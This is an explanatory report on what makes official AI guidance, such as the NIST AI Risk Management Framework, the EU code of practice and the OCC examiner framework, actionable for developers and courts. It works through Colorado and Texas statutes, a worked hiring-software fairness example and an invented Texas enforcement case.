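# What makes official AI guidance actionable for developers and courts

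## What is official AI guidance, and when is it actionable?

Official AI guidance is text that a public body issues or endorses on how to build or use artificial intelligence. It is not binding by itself, so lawyers class it as soft law. *How soft law is used in AI governance*, a Brookings paper by Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez and Gary Marchant, defines soft law as any program that sets serious expectations about conduct but that a government cannot directly enforce. Companies and charities also write soft law, but it is official guidance only if a public body endorses it. Hard law means statutes and regulations, and a company that breaks one can face a fine, a court order or a lawsuit.

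The main attraction of soft law is speed. An agency can publish a framework without a legislative vote and revise it when the technology changes. AI legislation can be out of date before it clears committee, as Liu (2026) observes in *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers*. But compliance with soft law depends on reputation, public scrutiny and companies' internal governance, according to Pasqua in *Bridging Soft and Hard Law in AI Governance*, and firms may disregard voluntary guidelines when commercial or political pressure is strong.

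Sometimes a third party supplies the missing pressure to comply. In Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem*, Marchant gives the example of stem cell research, where the top journals expect authors to show that they followed the field's agreed standards, so researchers who want to publish there follow them. *Soft law 2.0*, an article on the Arizona State research, points out that insurers and grant-makers can impose similar conditions. An industry may also regulate itself to avoid legislation, which is how video games got their rating system.

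Liu gives a longer example. In 2014 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, published a voluntary framework for cybersecurity. Two years later federal officials reorganized the yearly audits of agencies' security around the framework's five functions, and in 2017 an executive order and a budget-office memo gave each agency 90 days to report how it was putting the framework into practice. An agency that did badly risked its IT budget. Contractors followed, and states including Ohio and Utah gave companies with matching security programs a defense against lawsuits over data breaches. The framework is still voluntary for private industry as a whole. A consumer privacy blueprint that the Obama administration issued in 2012 did not gain similar force. No one in Congress sponsored a draft bill to make it law, and the government had no budget or contract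 it could use to pressure companies like Facebook. Two cases picked for contrast cannot show how often soft law becomes binding, but in both the outcome depended more on audits, budgets and contracts than on the text.

### Three families of guidance

A voluntary framework is separate from any binding rule. The best-known one for AI is NIST's 2023 AI Risk Management Framework, a general method for finding and handling the risks of an AI system. No agency penalizes a company merely for not using it.

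A code of practice attached to a statute is backed by binding law. The EU AI Act, a regulation adopted in 2024, places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, which can do many different tasks. The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, describes ways to meet those duties. A provider may decline to sign the code, but it must then show in another way that it complies with the Act.

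An agency guidance document comes from a regulator that already has power over its readers. On November 4, 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, issued a framework for its examiners on banks' use of "super intelligence", the name federal agencies have used for AI since an executive order that September. The OCC said that nothing in the framework sets enforceable standards and that it does not expect banks to assess themselves against it, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). Banks still have an obvious reason to read it, because it is written for their examiners. Nine days after its release, the law firm Morrison Foerster's client alert, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), listed points in it "for banks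 to be aware of".

### Actionable for a developer, actionable for a court

A developer, the company that builds an AI model or system, reads guidance before anything has gone wrong. Guidance is actionable for a developer if the developer can tell from it what to do and when the work is done. "Run this test on every release, and hold the release back if the error rate exceeds this figure" meets that standard. "Manage the risks of your system" is too vague, because an engineer could work on it forever or stop after an hour and have an equal claim to have complied. A deployer, which uses the system on customers, staff or the public, needs the same clarity.

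Much official guidance is fairly vague. Bryan Choi, a law professor, wrote in *AI Malpractice* (2024) that much of the NIST framework "remains underdetermined" and that it is not a checklist. The OCC (2026) wrote that uses of AI with graver consequences "may warrant" tighter limits and closer human oversight, but it did not specify how much control is enough. It also wrote that a simple rules-based agent with authority to initiate transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafting. Engineers can use that comparison immediately to rank their own systems by risk.

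Developers have to choose which guidance to follow before they can act on it, and clear instructions help less when several sets compete. In *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025) point to a dataset of more than 1,400 AI and AI-related standards from international bodies and report that firms are unsure which ones to follow.

A court turns to guidance after somebody has been hurt or lost money, when a judge or jury must decide whether the defendant's conduct, perhaps years earlier, was good enough. Hurwitz and Lu (2026), in *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation*, gathered 107 US cases that discuss industry standards and identified the questions that recur in them: whether the standard applies to this kind of defendant and risk, whether it existed at the time of the conduct, and what the party relying on it wants to prove. Guidance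 is actionable for a court when evidence can answer such questions and then show whether the defendant met the test.

Guidance that is useful to a court may be less useful to a developer, and vice versa. Courts routinely apply open-ended tests, and a jury can decide, with help from experts, what a reasonable company would have done, but that question gives an engineer little to go on in advance. The OCC calls its framework a "living document" and intends to update it regularly, which suits a developer who wants current advice. However, a court reviewing a two-year-old loan decision would first have to establish which version was current when the decision was made.

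### Rules and standards

Lawyers have long called precise duties rules and open-ended duties standards. A rule fixes in advance what counts as compliance, while a standard leaves a judge or regulator to decide that afterwards, on the facts of the case. Hurwitz and Lu contrast state laws that require headlights at night with the federal duty to provide a safe workplace. Courts routinely treat driving without headlights as negligence in itself, but they tend to treat a breach of the workplace duty only as evidence of negligence.

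The word "standard" is confusing here because it also refers to technical documents such as ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organization, and appears in "standard of care". "Threshold" and "principle" are clearer. A threshold is a specific test, usually a number, that people can check with little judgment. A principle is a broad instruction whose meaning people settle case by case. Neither term indicates whether a text is binding. The safe-workplace duty is a principle with the force of law, while a voluntary code can contain many numerical thresholds.

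A company whose software screens job applicants might have a duty written as a principle, such as *test adequately for bias*. Its engineer must then decide which groups to compare, which measure of bias to use, how much data is enough and how large a gap is too large. She may not learn whether she chose well until a regulator or plaintiff challenges her choices. But the principle also covers forms of bias that its drafters never thought of, and the company cannot satisfy it with a test it knows is useless.

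Written as a threshold, the duty would require each group's selection rate to be at least four-fifths of the highest group's rate. US federal agencies adopted that ratio as a rule of thumb for employment selection in 1978. If the software selects 30 percent of men (60 of 200) and 22 percent of women (33 of 150), the ratio is 0.73, which is below 0.8, so the software fails. Anyone can do this calculation, including a judge ten years later.

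Even with this number, someone must still decide how many applicants make a fair sample. With ten applicants in each group, selecting four men and three women gives a failing ratio of 0.75, but selecting one more woman would turn it into a pass. The ratio also measures only selection rates. Software that picked applicants at random would usually pass in a large pool, and so would software that judged men well and women badly but selected both at the same rate. The developer may be unable to calculate the ratio because the employers who deploy the product hold the applicants' records. Which form of guidance is worth having depends partly on economics, above all on how often the same situation comes up.

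A clear breach of a clear rule also doesn't always decide a lawsuit. In *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), which Hurwitz and Lu discuss, a practitioner without a medical license injured a patient. New York's highest court refused to let the jury infer negligence from the missing license, because breaking a statute supports that inference only if the breach is logically connected to the carelessness the patient alleges.

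### Standard of care, defense, presumption

Courts judge negligence against the standard of care, which is how carefully a reasonable person or company would have acted. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court found tugboat owners negligent for going to sea without radios that would have brought them a storm warning, although carrying radios was not customary in the trade. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a whole industry may lag behind. What others do, or what a respected document recommends, is therefore evidence of reasonable care but seldom conclusive. Fryc's *Incentives or Obligations?* quotes a 2012 federal decision, in a case against a cruise line, that treated advisory guidelines this way, as admissible but "not conclusive". Marchant (2025) argues that private safety standards for self-driving cars should give a manufacturer that followed them a partial defense, and give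 plaintiffs partial support against one that did not.

An affirmative defense lets a defendant escape liability by proving certain facts. According to Fryc, a 2025 Texas statute gives such a defense to developers and deployers that comply with NIST's AI framework or another recognized framework.

A rebuttable presumption is something a court or regulator takes as true until the other side disproves it. For example, under Washington State bill HB 2157, a deployer whose risk program conforms to the NIST framework or ISO 42001 would start with a presumption in its favor.

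In both arrangements the company must first show that it followed the text. With an affirmative defense, that proof can end the claim. With a presumption, the injured party can still show that the company is liable, as the plaintiffs did in a 2021 Texas case against Toyota that Hurwitz and Lu cite. People use "safe harbor" for both arrangements and for outright immunity, so the term alone gives little indication of how much protection a company has. *Private Standards as Liability Shields* contains a proposal that states shield AI systems that conform to recognized risk management standards. The strength of that protection would depend on what the company and the injured party each had to prove.

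### Cited, adopted, enforced

A text is *cited* when others refer to it. Citations are easy to count, but one official text can cite another without any developer changing their code. Pasqua reports that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy countries, lists more than 900 national AI policies and initiatives aligned with its AI Principles, across more than 80 countries. He takes the Principles' appearance in national strategies as a sign of tangible influence. This may be right, but it doesn't show that the Principles have influenced developers.

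A text is *adopted* when organizations change their practice to follow it. A written policy doesn't show adoption if nobody carries it out. If a board approves a document naming the NIST framework and the company posts it on its website, but the engineers go on shipping as before, the company would still answer yes to a survey asking whether it "uses" the framework. A company that already tested its models may also relabel those tests in the framework's vocabulary, so its practice matches the text even though the text didn't change it. Good evidence of adoption is a change in practice, such as a test that the team did not run last year or a release that it delayed.

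A text is *enforced* when someone suffers consequences for departing from it. Few penalties could mean that everyone complies, that nobody checks, or that the regulator applies pressure in private, as bank supervisors often do. A high count can also mislead if the penalties were for something else, such as deceiving customers about which framework the company followed.

Gutierrez and Marchant's 2021 survey, whose figures are now historical, found 634 AI soft law programs published up to the end of 2019, about 90 percent of them from 2017 to 2019. The public sector had created 36 percent. Most of the programs were general in form. *Soft law 2.0* lists 344 recommendations or strategies and 158 sets of principles, compared with 60 standards. Only about 30 percent of the programs publicly mentioned any mechanism for enforcement or implementation.

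Even that figure is generous as a measure of enforcement, because the survey's list of mechanisms includes staff training, internal committees and a "champion" for the cause inside the organization, as well as verification by outsiders. A company that trains its staff has not exposed anyone to consequences. On the other hand, the figure may miss mechanisms that some programs never publicized. The researchers classified documents and did not measure conduct, so the survey cannot show how many of the 634 programs changed what anyone did. It also predates the main AI texts from NIST, the EU and the OCC. NIST published its framework in January 2023, three years after the survey's cutoff.

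## What does the NIST framework ask for, and who uses it?

NIST published the AI Risk Management Framework on January 26, 2023, for organizations that build, buy or use AI. In the first part, NIST lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy AI system, which should be valid and reliable, safe, secure and resilient, accountable and transparent, explainable and interpretable, protective of privacy, and fair, with harmful biases under control. The second part, the Core, lists the outcomes an organization should work toward.

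NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) has four functions, which break down into 19 categories and 72 subcategories:

| Function | Purpose | Categories | Subcategories | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | Set policies, assign responsibility, train staff | 6 | 19 | Keep an inventory of AI systems (Govern 1.6) |
| Map | Establish what a system is for and whom it could affect | 5 | 18 | Write down the organization's risk tolerance (Map 1.5) |
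| Measure | Test and monitor the system | 4 | 22 | Evaluate fairness and bias (Measure 2.11) |
| Manage | Decide what to do about the risks | 4 | 13 | Decide whether deployment should go ahead (Manage 1.1) |

An organization would usually set up Govern first, then map a system's risks, and keep measuring and managing them for as long as the system is in use.

Each subcategory is a short statement of an outcome. Some are concrete enough for an auditor to check, such as Manage 2.4, under which someone is responsible for shutting down a system that stops behaving as intended. Others are much looser. Govern 4.1 calls for policies that foster a "safety-first mindset", and two auditors could easily disagree about whether a company has one. About half of the subcategories call for a written record, but none contains a numerical limit. NIST lets organizations choose among the subcategories and wrote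 that the actions "do not constitute a checklist".

The Playbook, a companion website, adds suggested actions, questions to answer in writing and further reading for each subcategory. It is also optional, and NIST invites organizations to borrow "as many – or as few" of the suggestions as suit them.

### A hiring tool under Measure 2.11

Suppose the company behind the applicant-screening software in the earlier example follows the framework. It begins with Map, where it writes down who will use the software, which applicants the software could harm and how much risk the company will accept. Then it comes to Measure 2.11, which consists almost entirely of the statement that fairness and bias "are evaluated and results are documented".

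The Playbook gives the company's engineer much more detail, with two dozen suggested actions for this subcategory in NIST's *Measure*. She first identifies the kind of harm, which here is mainly that a qualified person loses the chance of a job. She lists the groups that the software might harm, including overlapping groups such as older women, and calculates how it treats each one. If she finds a gap, she looks for causes, such as a ZIP code that stands in for race. She also checks whether the software screens out people with disabilities, because NIST warns that failing to address such problems may create legal risks in employment. Finally, the company defines "acceptable levels of difference" between groups and decides what it will do if the software exceeds them.

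The engineer still has to choose a measure of fairness, and her choice can decide whether the software looks biased. Two of the measures in the Playbook are demographic parity and equal opportunity. Demographic parity compares the selection rates of all applicants in each group. The software selects 30 percent of men and 22 percent of women, so the gap is 8 percentage points. Equal opportunity compares the rates among qualified applicants only. Suppose that 90 of the 200 men and 50 of the 150 women were qualified, and that the software selected 54 of those men and 30 of those women. Both rates are 60 percent, so there is no gap. Equal opportunity also depends on who decides which applicants were qualified. If the managers who made that judgment underrated women, the measure may hide that bias.

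NIST does not set a pass mark for either measure. A company that accepts gaps of up to 10 points would pass the software on demographic parity, and one that accepts only 5 would fail it, but both would have done what Measure 2.11 describes. Similarly, under Measure 2.6, the safety subcategory, a system's remaining risk should not exceed "the risk tolerance", but the organization sets that tolerance itself under Map 1.5. In the Playbook, NIST suggests that organizations document how they arrive at their tolerance and review it regularly, but it does not suggest a level. Manage 1.1 covers the decision to release the software, and the Core does not tie that decision to any particular test result.

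The law can sometimes supply the missing number. The Playbook advises companies to consider legal frameworks when they decide what difference is acceptable. A US company that followed this advice would soon find the four-fifths ratio, which this software fails. But that ratio applies only to employment selection, and a company whose product isn't covered by a similar rule of thumb would have to set its own limit.

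The engineer's team could file these records:

- a description of the software's purpose, its users and the people it could affect (Map 1.1)
- the largest gap the company will accept, with the date and the reasons (Map 1.5)
- the test data and tools (Measure 2.1)
- the fairness measures the team chose, and those it considered and rejected (Measure 1.1)
- the results for each group (Measure 2.11)
- the comments of reviewers who did not build the software (Measure 1.3)
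- the decision to release, change or withdraw the software (Manage 1.1)

The Playbook specifically includes the rejected measures. Without that entry, a team could calculate both gaps and file only the flattering one. The date on the company's limit also matters. If the company wrote down a limit of 5 points in March and released the software in June with a gap of 8, a judge could see that it had exceeded its own limit without knowing any statistics. Without a written limit, the file would show what the company knew, but the court would still have to decide whether 8 points was too much.

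### How many organizations use it

There is no good measurement of how many organizations have implemented the framework. The closest figure comes from a survey that McKinsey, a consulting firm, ran with the AI Index, a yearly report from Stanford University. About 500 organizations answered between December 2025 and January 2026, according to McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026). The respondents were responsible for, or had expertise in, AI governance, risk management or AI investment. McKinsey advises companies on AI, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

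Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* includes a survey that asked organizations which regulations and standards had influenced their decisions about responsible AI. The NIST framework was named by 33 percent, compared with 60 percent for the EU's data protection law, 43 percent for the EU AI Act, 36 percent for ISO 42001 and 16 percent for the OECD's AI Principles. The difference between NIST and ISO 42001 may be chance, since even a random sample of 500 would have a margin of error of about 4 points. There is no trend to report, because the previous year's survey did not offer the NIST framework as an answer. The survey had no respondents from China.

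Asking whether the NIST framework "influenced" someone is a weak test of whether they use it, because a respondent could truthfully choose it after a lawyer mentioned it in a meeting. In the same survey, 21 percent named the "US Presidential Executive Order on AI", slightly more than the year before, although President Trump had revoked the Biden-era order in early 2025. Some of those respondents may have meant a newer order, and others may still have been using policies they wrote under the old one, but the survey answers don't distinguish between them.

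The survey's questions about practice drew less encouraging answers. Organizations averaged 2.3 on McKinsey's four-level scale for responsible AI work, where level 2 means an organization is still integrating its practices and level 3 means all the necessary practices are in place. Only 22 percent of respondents said they were actively mitigating risks to equity and fairness, the subject of Measure 2.11. More organizations therefore named the NIST framework as an influence than reported working on one of the main risks it covers. The framework's users did not necessarily ignore fairness, since many of them may use AI only for tasks such as writing code, where bias between groups of people is a smaller concern.

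ISACA (2026), a professional association for people who work in IT audit and governance, polled more than 3,400 "digital trust professionals". It reported that 38 percent of organizations had a formal AI policy, up from 28 percent a year earlier, and that 25 percent had no active policy. In the McKinsey survey, only 11 percent said they had not implemented responsible AI policies. The samples may explain part of the difference, because people whose job is AI governance are more likely to work somewhere with a policy. Neither figure shows how many policies follow NIST's framework.

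A better survey would be hard to design, because NIST lets organizations choose what to use. A company that applies 5 of the 72 subcategories and one that applies all of them can both correctly say they use the framework. Asking about one subcategory at a time would be more informative. For Measure 2.11, a researcher could ask when the company last compared results between groups, how large a gap it was prepared to accept and whether a result had ever delayed a release. Until someone collects answers like these, the 33 percent figure is better evidence that organizations refer to the framework than that they have adopted it.

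### Is the framework too general to act on?

Bryan Choi's complaint that much of the framework is underdetermined resembles an earlier one from researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, who began their work while NIST was still drafting. Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues (2022), in *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management*, focused on catastrophes, such as an attack on critical infrastructure or a failure that spreads across many industries because their products all rely on the same AI model. NIST had acknowledged such risks. But in a February 2023 revision of their paper, a month after the framework came out, Barrett and colleagues observed that NIST still treated them more as "challenges" than as a subject for detailed guidance. They assumed that NIST lacked the resources to write that guidance, so they drafted some.

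They proposed guidance for the first version only if it met all of their criteria. It had to be understandable to users, impose no unreasonable costs, fit the risk management that businesses already do, and remain usable for about ten years. It also had to be "measurable or at least documentable", which they took to mean that a programmer's automated test or an auditor could check it, even if the result was not a number.

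Under subcategory Map 5.1, an organization records the likelihood and magnitude of each impact it has identified, but the Core has no scale for magnitude, so one team's "serious" might be another team's "moderate". Barrett and colleagues supplied a scale, adapted from NIST's own guide to security risk assessments, and a list of impacts to look for, including damage to a critical infrastructure sector and harm to democratic institutions. They also drafted guidance on foreseeing misuse, on human rights and on reporting incidents. They left harder subjects for later work, most importantly a separate supplement for general-purpose AI.

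With these additions, two teams could rate the same danger in the same terms, and an auditor could check their work. The scale would not set a limit on how much danger is acceptable. Barrett and colleagues acknowledged this, and where nobody can yet measure a risk, they aimed for a process that outsiders can verify. They still saw a practical reason to follow the framework, because insurers or courts might come to expect reasonable use of it as part of due care.

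They also conceded to NIST that guidance with great detail for one industry may be unusable in others, so they aimed for a middle level. NIST has made much the same argument for flexibility. In Washington Technology's *NIST to Release New Playbook for AI Best Practices* (2022), Reva Schwartz, a research scientist at the agency, presented the Playbook as a guide for organizations to tailor to their own structure rather than a rigid checklist. Stanford HAI points out, for example, that a fairness measure that works for a hiring tool may not apply to medical diagnosis. In the Playbook, NIST also warns that people can oversimplify or game fixed measures, and it recommends reviewing the chosen measures regularly.

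This is a good argument for keeping numbers out of the Core, which has to serve hospitals, banks and video game studios. The argument is weaker for a single use such as hiring, where US agencies already have the four-fifths ratio, a flawed measure. A framework can stay general if each setting has more specific guidance.

### Profiles

NIST adapts the framework to particular settings or technologies through versions called profiles. The best known is the Generative AI Profile of July 2024, for systems that produce text, images and other content. *NIST AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 + Generative AI Profile*, an independent summary, lists the profile's 12 risks, which range from help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons to environmental damage. The profile partly fills the gap that Barrett and colleagues identified in their paper two years earlier, though the timing does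 not show that the paper prompted it.

If the hiring company used a language model to summarize résumés, several of the 12 risks would apply. "Confabulation" means confidently stating something false, such as that an applicant has a degree she never earned. "Value chain" risks come from relying on other companies' models and data. The engineer could test for both by checking a sample of summaries against the original résumés, and repeating the check whenever the supplier changes its model. This gives her a clearer starting point than a general instruction to evaluate whether the system is reliable, though she would still have to decide how many false degrees per thousand summaries to accept.

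In NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, a use-case profile applies the framework's functions to a setting according to the user's own requirements, risk tolerance and resources. Two hospitals could therefore work from the same profile and accept different error rates. There may be good reasons for the difference, for example if one hospital has a doctor check every output. A patient's lawyer would have to examine those reasons before the profile could help much.

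Profiles also take time to write. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a topic page updated in September 2026, lists a concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure. AgentScout's *AI Governance Week* (2026) dates this early step to April 7, 2026, more than three years after the framework came out. NIST is further along in cybersecurity, where *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) is a preliminary draft on how to secure AI systems, use AI for defense and resist attacks that use AI. But this is a profile of NIST's older cybersecurity framework, so a company that follows it has not thereby applied the AI framework.

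### Newer guidance and the coming revision

NIST released its latest draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* ("SI" stands for super intelligence), for comment on November 24, 2026. It covers a much narrower subject, uplift, which is the improvement in what people can do when an AI system helps them. To measure it, an evaluator might give the same laboratory-planning task to two groups, one with an AI model and one with only a search engine. If 30 percent of the first group and 20 percent of the second succeed, the uplift is 10 percentage points.

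Guidance on one kind of test can cover details that a framework for all AI systems has to leave out, such as how skilled the participants should be, how long they may work and which tools the comparison group may use. These choices affect the result. For example, a trial with beginners could miss a large benefit to experts. A shared method would let developers and regulators compare results across models.

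The draft describes how to measure uplift but doesn't set a limit. A developer who measures an uplift of 10 points still has to decide whether to release the model, and 10 points would matter far more for making a nerve agent than for passing a chemistry exam. The draft is evidence that NIST is taking on more specific subjects, but it may change because NIST is accepting comments until February 22, 2027.

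NIST is revising the framework. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. NIST has since added a notice of the revision to the Core, and it will update the Playbook after the revised version is finished. *NIST AI RMF*, a third-party guide for developers, refers to a version 1.1, but the text on NIST's site is still version 1.0.

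Govern 3, which covers diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility in the workforce, is an obvious candidate for change. The future of Measure 2.11 is harder to predict, because the plan's list does not include fairness or bias by name. The hiring company would be wise to record which version it followed and keep a copy. Texas has written the framework into a statute, so a new version could affect what a company has to prove in its defense.

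## How do state laws turn a voluntary framework into a duty or a defense?

A US state legislature can give an outside text such as the NIST framework legal force in two main ways. It can require companies to follow or consider the text, so that ignoring it breaks the law. Or it can reward companies that follow the text, usually with a defense if the state later sues them. Under the second kind of law, a company isn't penalized for ignoring the text, but it usually has one less defense if it is sued.

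How much a company has to do depends on the law's wording. "Consider", "comply with" and "substantially comply with" are different tests, though summaries of these laws often treat them as the same.

### Colorado's duty and defense

In May 2024, Colorado used both methods in an Act on "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that helps decide who gets a job or a home (Colorado General Assembly, 2024). Deployers had to "implement a risk management policy and program" that was "reasonable considering" the latest version of the NIST framework, ISO 42001 or another recognized framework at least as strict as the Act. Reasonableness also depended on the deployer's size, the nature of its AI systems and the sensitivity of its data. Some deployers with fewer than 50 employees were exempt.

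Fryc describes this as a duty to run a program that "aligns with" one of the frameworks, but the statute's word, "considering," is looser. A deployer could have left out parts of the NIST framework if its program was still reasonable for a company of its size, though it could not have ignored the frameworks altogether, because the attorney general would have considered them when judging the program.

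The defense was stricter because a company had to discover and cure the violation through feedback it had encouraged, adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the system fail) or an internal review. It also had to be "otherwise in compliance with" both the NIST framework and ISO 42001, or with a substitute that was either at least as strict as the Act or designated by the attorney general. The company had the burden of proving all this.

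A deployer that used only the NIST framework could therefore have met the duty and still failed to qualify for the defense. It might have argued that the NIST framework was an adequate substitute by itself, but that reading would have given the "and" no effect, and courts usually avoid readings that make part of a statute pointless.

The defense applied only when the attorney general sued to enforce the Act, so a job applicant who sued under ordinary discrimination law would not have faced it. A deployer also had to notify the attorney general within 90 days of discovering that its system had caused discrimination, so it could not have fixed the problem quietly and relied on the defense later.

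The Act also treated a bank as fully compliant if its supervisor examined it under published guidance or regulations on high-risk AI that imposed requirements equivalent to the Act's own, including regular audits for discrimination. A legislature can therefore let guidance replace its own rules for an industry. The OCC's November 2026 framework probably would not have qualified, because the OCC said the framework sets no enforceable standards.

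### The lawsuit and the repeal

Colorado had already postponed the Act to June 30, 2026. On April 9, xAI, which develops the Grok language model, sued the state's attorney general, Phil Weiser, in federal court to challenge the Act, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg. The Justice Department intervened on xAI's side with an argument that did not depend on the Act's mention of NIST. It claimed that the Act violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection because it required companies to prevent unintentional differences in outcome between groups while exempting some discrimination meant to advance diversity.

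The two sides soon agreed to wait. In a joint motion quoted by StateScoop, Weiser said he did "not intend to enforce" the Act, or any replacement, until the state had finished writing rules. On April 27 a magistrate judge barred penalties and investigations for any violation occurring up to 14 days after the court rules on the injunction xAI plans to request, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). The order did not decide whether the Act was constitutional.

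Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement for Colorado's 2024 AI Act on May 14. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless xAI's lawsuit delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026). The 2024 Act was "never implemented" (Zweifel-Keegan, *A view from DC*, 2026), so no deployer ever had to run a risk program under it.

The enacted replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), contains no reference to NIST, ISO or any other risk management framework, and no defense for following one. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, wrongly reported that deployers must still run risk management programs and that following the NIST framework can still be an affirmative defense. Fryc had already noted that a state working group removed the outside standards from its proposed revision.

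The new law mostly requires disclosure. A deployer must tell people when an automated tool will materially influence an important decision about them. If the decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to explain the tool's part in it. The person can then ask to correct wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, to have a human reconsider the decision. Developers must give deployers documents on the tool's intended uses, categories of training data and known limitations.

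The hiring-software company from the earlier example therefore gains no defense in Colorado by following the NIST framework. Its NIST file would still help with the required statement of intended uses, because the file describes the software's purpose. The file's results for each group might also reveal a limitation that the company has to disclose to employers.

Until 2030, Colorado companies will have a chance to fix violations instead. If the attorney general thinks a company can fix a violation, he must send a notice and wait 60 days before suing. He can skip the notice and wait for knowing or repeated violations. The chance to fix a violation does not depend on whether the company followed any framework.

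Weiser's office also said, in a letter accompanying its October 2026 draft rules, that it will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. The letter is itself non-binding guidance. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, Crenshaw (2026) objected in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that the letter did not define such violations and could not bind later enforcement decisions. He asked the state to put the policy into the rules. The Chamber has an interest in weaker enforcement, but its complaint about uncertainty is fair.

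### What the Texas defense requires

The Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* has been in force since January 1, 2026. Only the attorney general can sue under it, although a state agency can later sanction a company that it licenses. Under section 552.105(e), a defendant "may not be found liable" if it "discovers a violation of this chapter through" one of four things:

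- feedback from a developer, deployer or other person who believes there has been a violation
- testing, including adversarial testing
- following guidelines from state agencies
- an internal review process, if the defendant "substantially complies" with the most recent version of NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognized framework

Under the section's wording, following the framework counts only if the company also discovered the violation through an internal review. A company that discovers a violation by testing does not need to have followed any framework.

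The sentence is easy to misread because the condition about the framework comes before the words "an internal review process", which it qualifies. Fryc's summary, that Texas gives a defense to companies that comply with a recognized framework, omits discovery. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Texas Legislature Passes Comprehensive AI Bill* includes it, but could be read to mean that all four kinds of discovery depend on the framework. A company relying on either summary might spend heavily on NIST paperwork and too little on finding violations.

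Unlike Colorado's 2024 defense, the Texas defense does not expressly require a company to fix the violations it finds. Read literally, it would let a company discover a violation, leave it in place and still escape liability. A judge might try to avoid that result, perhaps by relying on the Act's separate provisions on curing violations.

Two other provisions make the framework less valuable to a company in Texas. First, every defendant starts with a rebuttable presumption that it used reasonable care, whether or not it followed the NIST framework. Second, the ban on discrimination covers only AI developed or deployed "with the intent to unlawfully discriminate", and a difference in outcomes between groups does not prove intent by itself. The fairness tests under Measure 2.11 are good at finding accidental bias, which does not violate this ban.

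### An invented Texas case

Suppose a manager at the hiring-software company adds a rule in March that lowers the scores of applicants over 55, because a client wants younger staff. The directors do not know. In June an internal reviewer finds the rule in the software's change log and has it removed. By then, 40 older applicants have lost jobs they would otherwise have been offered. Assume a court would treat the manager's intent as the company's.

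One of the applicants complains through the attorney general's website. The attorney general can then investigate by demanding a description of the software, the measures the company uses to evaluate it, its known limitations and how the company monitors it after release. A company with good NIST documentation could use it to answer most of these questions.

On September 1, the attorney general notifies the company in writing that it has violated section 552.056, the ban on intentional discrimination. He cannot sue before October 31, the 60th day after the notice.

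Before that day, the company can prevent a lawsuit by curing the violation and sending a written statement confirming that it has done so, supplied documents showing how, and changed its policies to prevent another violation. The company reports that it deleted the rule, asked the client to reconsider the 40 applicants, and now requires two people to approve any change to scoring. If these steps cure the violation, the case ends without anyone having to decide whether the company followed NIST.

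Now suppose the attorney general sues, arguing that the company cannot cure the violation because the client has already filled the jobs. The penalty for an uncurable violation is $80,000 to $200,000. The Act does not specify whether one rule that harmed 40 people is one violation or 40. If it is 40, the penalties would total $3.2 million to $8 million.

For its defense, the company's lawyers would probably prefer to show that testing uncovered the rule, because they could then avoid any argument about frameworks. But the reviewer found it by reading a log, so they have to rely on the internal review. The Texas Act does not expressly assign the burden of proof for this defense, whereas Colorado's did, but a defendant claiming an exception would normally have to prove that it applies. The company would produce the reviewer's dated report to show that it discovered the violation in June, before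 the notice. It would then have to show that it substantially complied with a recognized framework. If its software does not generate text or other content, NIST's main framework would fit better than the Generative AI Profile.

The Act does not define "substantially complies," and the framework has no pass mark. If a judge measured compliance by the share of subcategories for which a company had records, such as 54 of 72 (75 percent), a missing training record would count as much as a missing fairness test. NIST also lets organizations choose among the subcategories, so a company need not cover all 72.

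A judge could instead ask whether the company carried out the parts of the framework relevant to this violation, such as comparing results by age, having someone who had not built the software review it, and giving someone the authority to stop a release. This approach fits NIST's text better, and experts could testify about what companies that take the framework seriously usually do.

The company's own written limit might then supply the missing number. If its April report showed a gap between age groups far above that limit and nobody investigated, the attorney general could argue that the company had not followed even its own version of the framework. A company that set a very high limit would avoid that problem but would have to explain its choice to the judge.

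Whichever approach the judge took, the company would not know whether it had complied until the ruling.

The result could change if the reviewer had missed the rule and the company had first learned of the violation from the attorney general. Even a perfect NIST file would not help, because the company's review would not have found the violation. Its lawyers might argue that the notice was "feedback" from a person who believed there had been a violation. The wording could support that reading, but a court would probably reject it, because every defendant receives a notice and would then have a defense.

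### Which version counts?

Colorado's 2024 Act referred to the "latest version" of the NIST framework, and the Texas Act refers to the "most recent version" of the Generative AI Profile. This wording keeps a statute current without a new vote, but it also lets a federal agency change what a company has to prove in state court. State courts have sometimes refused to let a legislature adopt an outside body's future texts, reasoning that lawmakers cannot give away their power to write the law.

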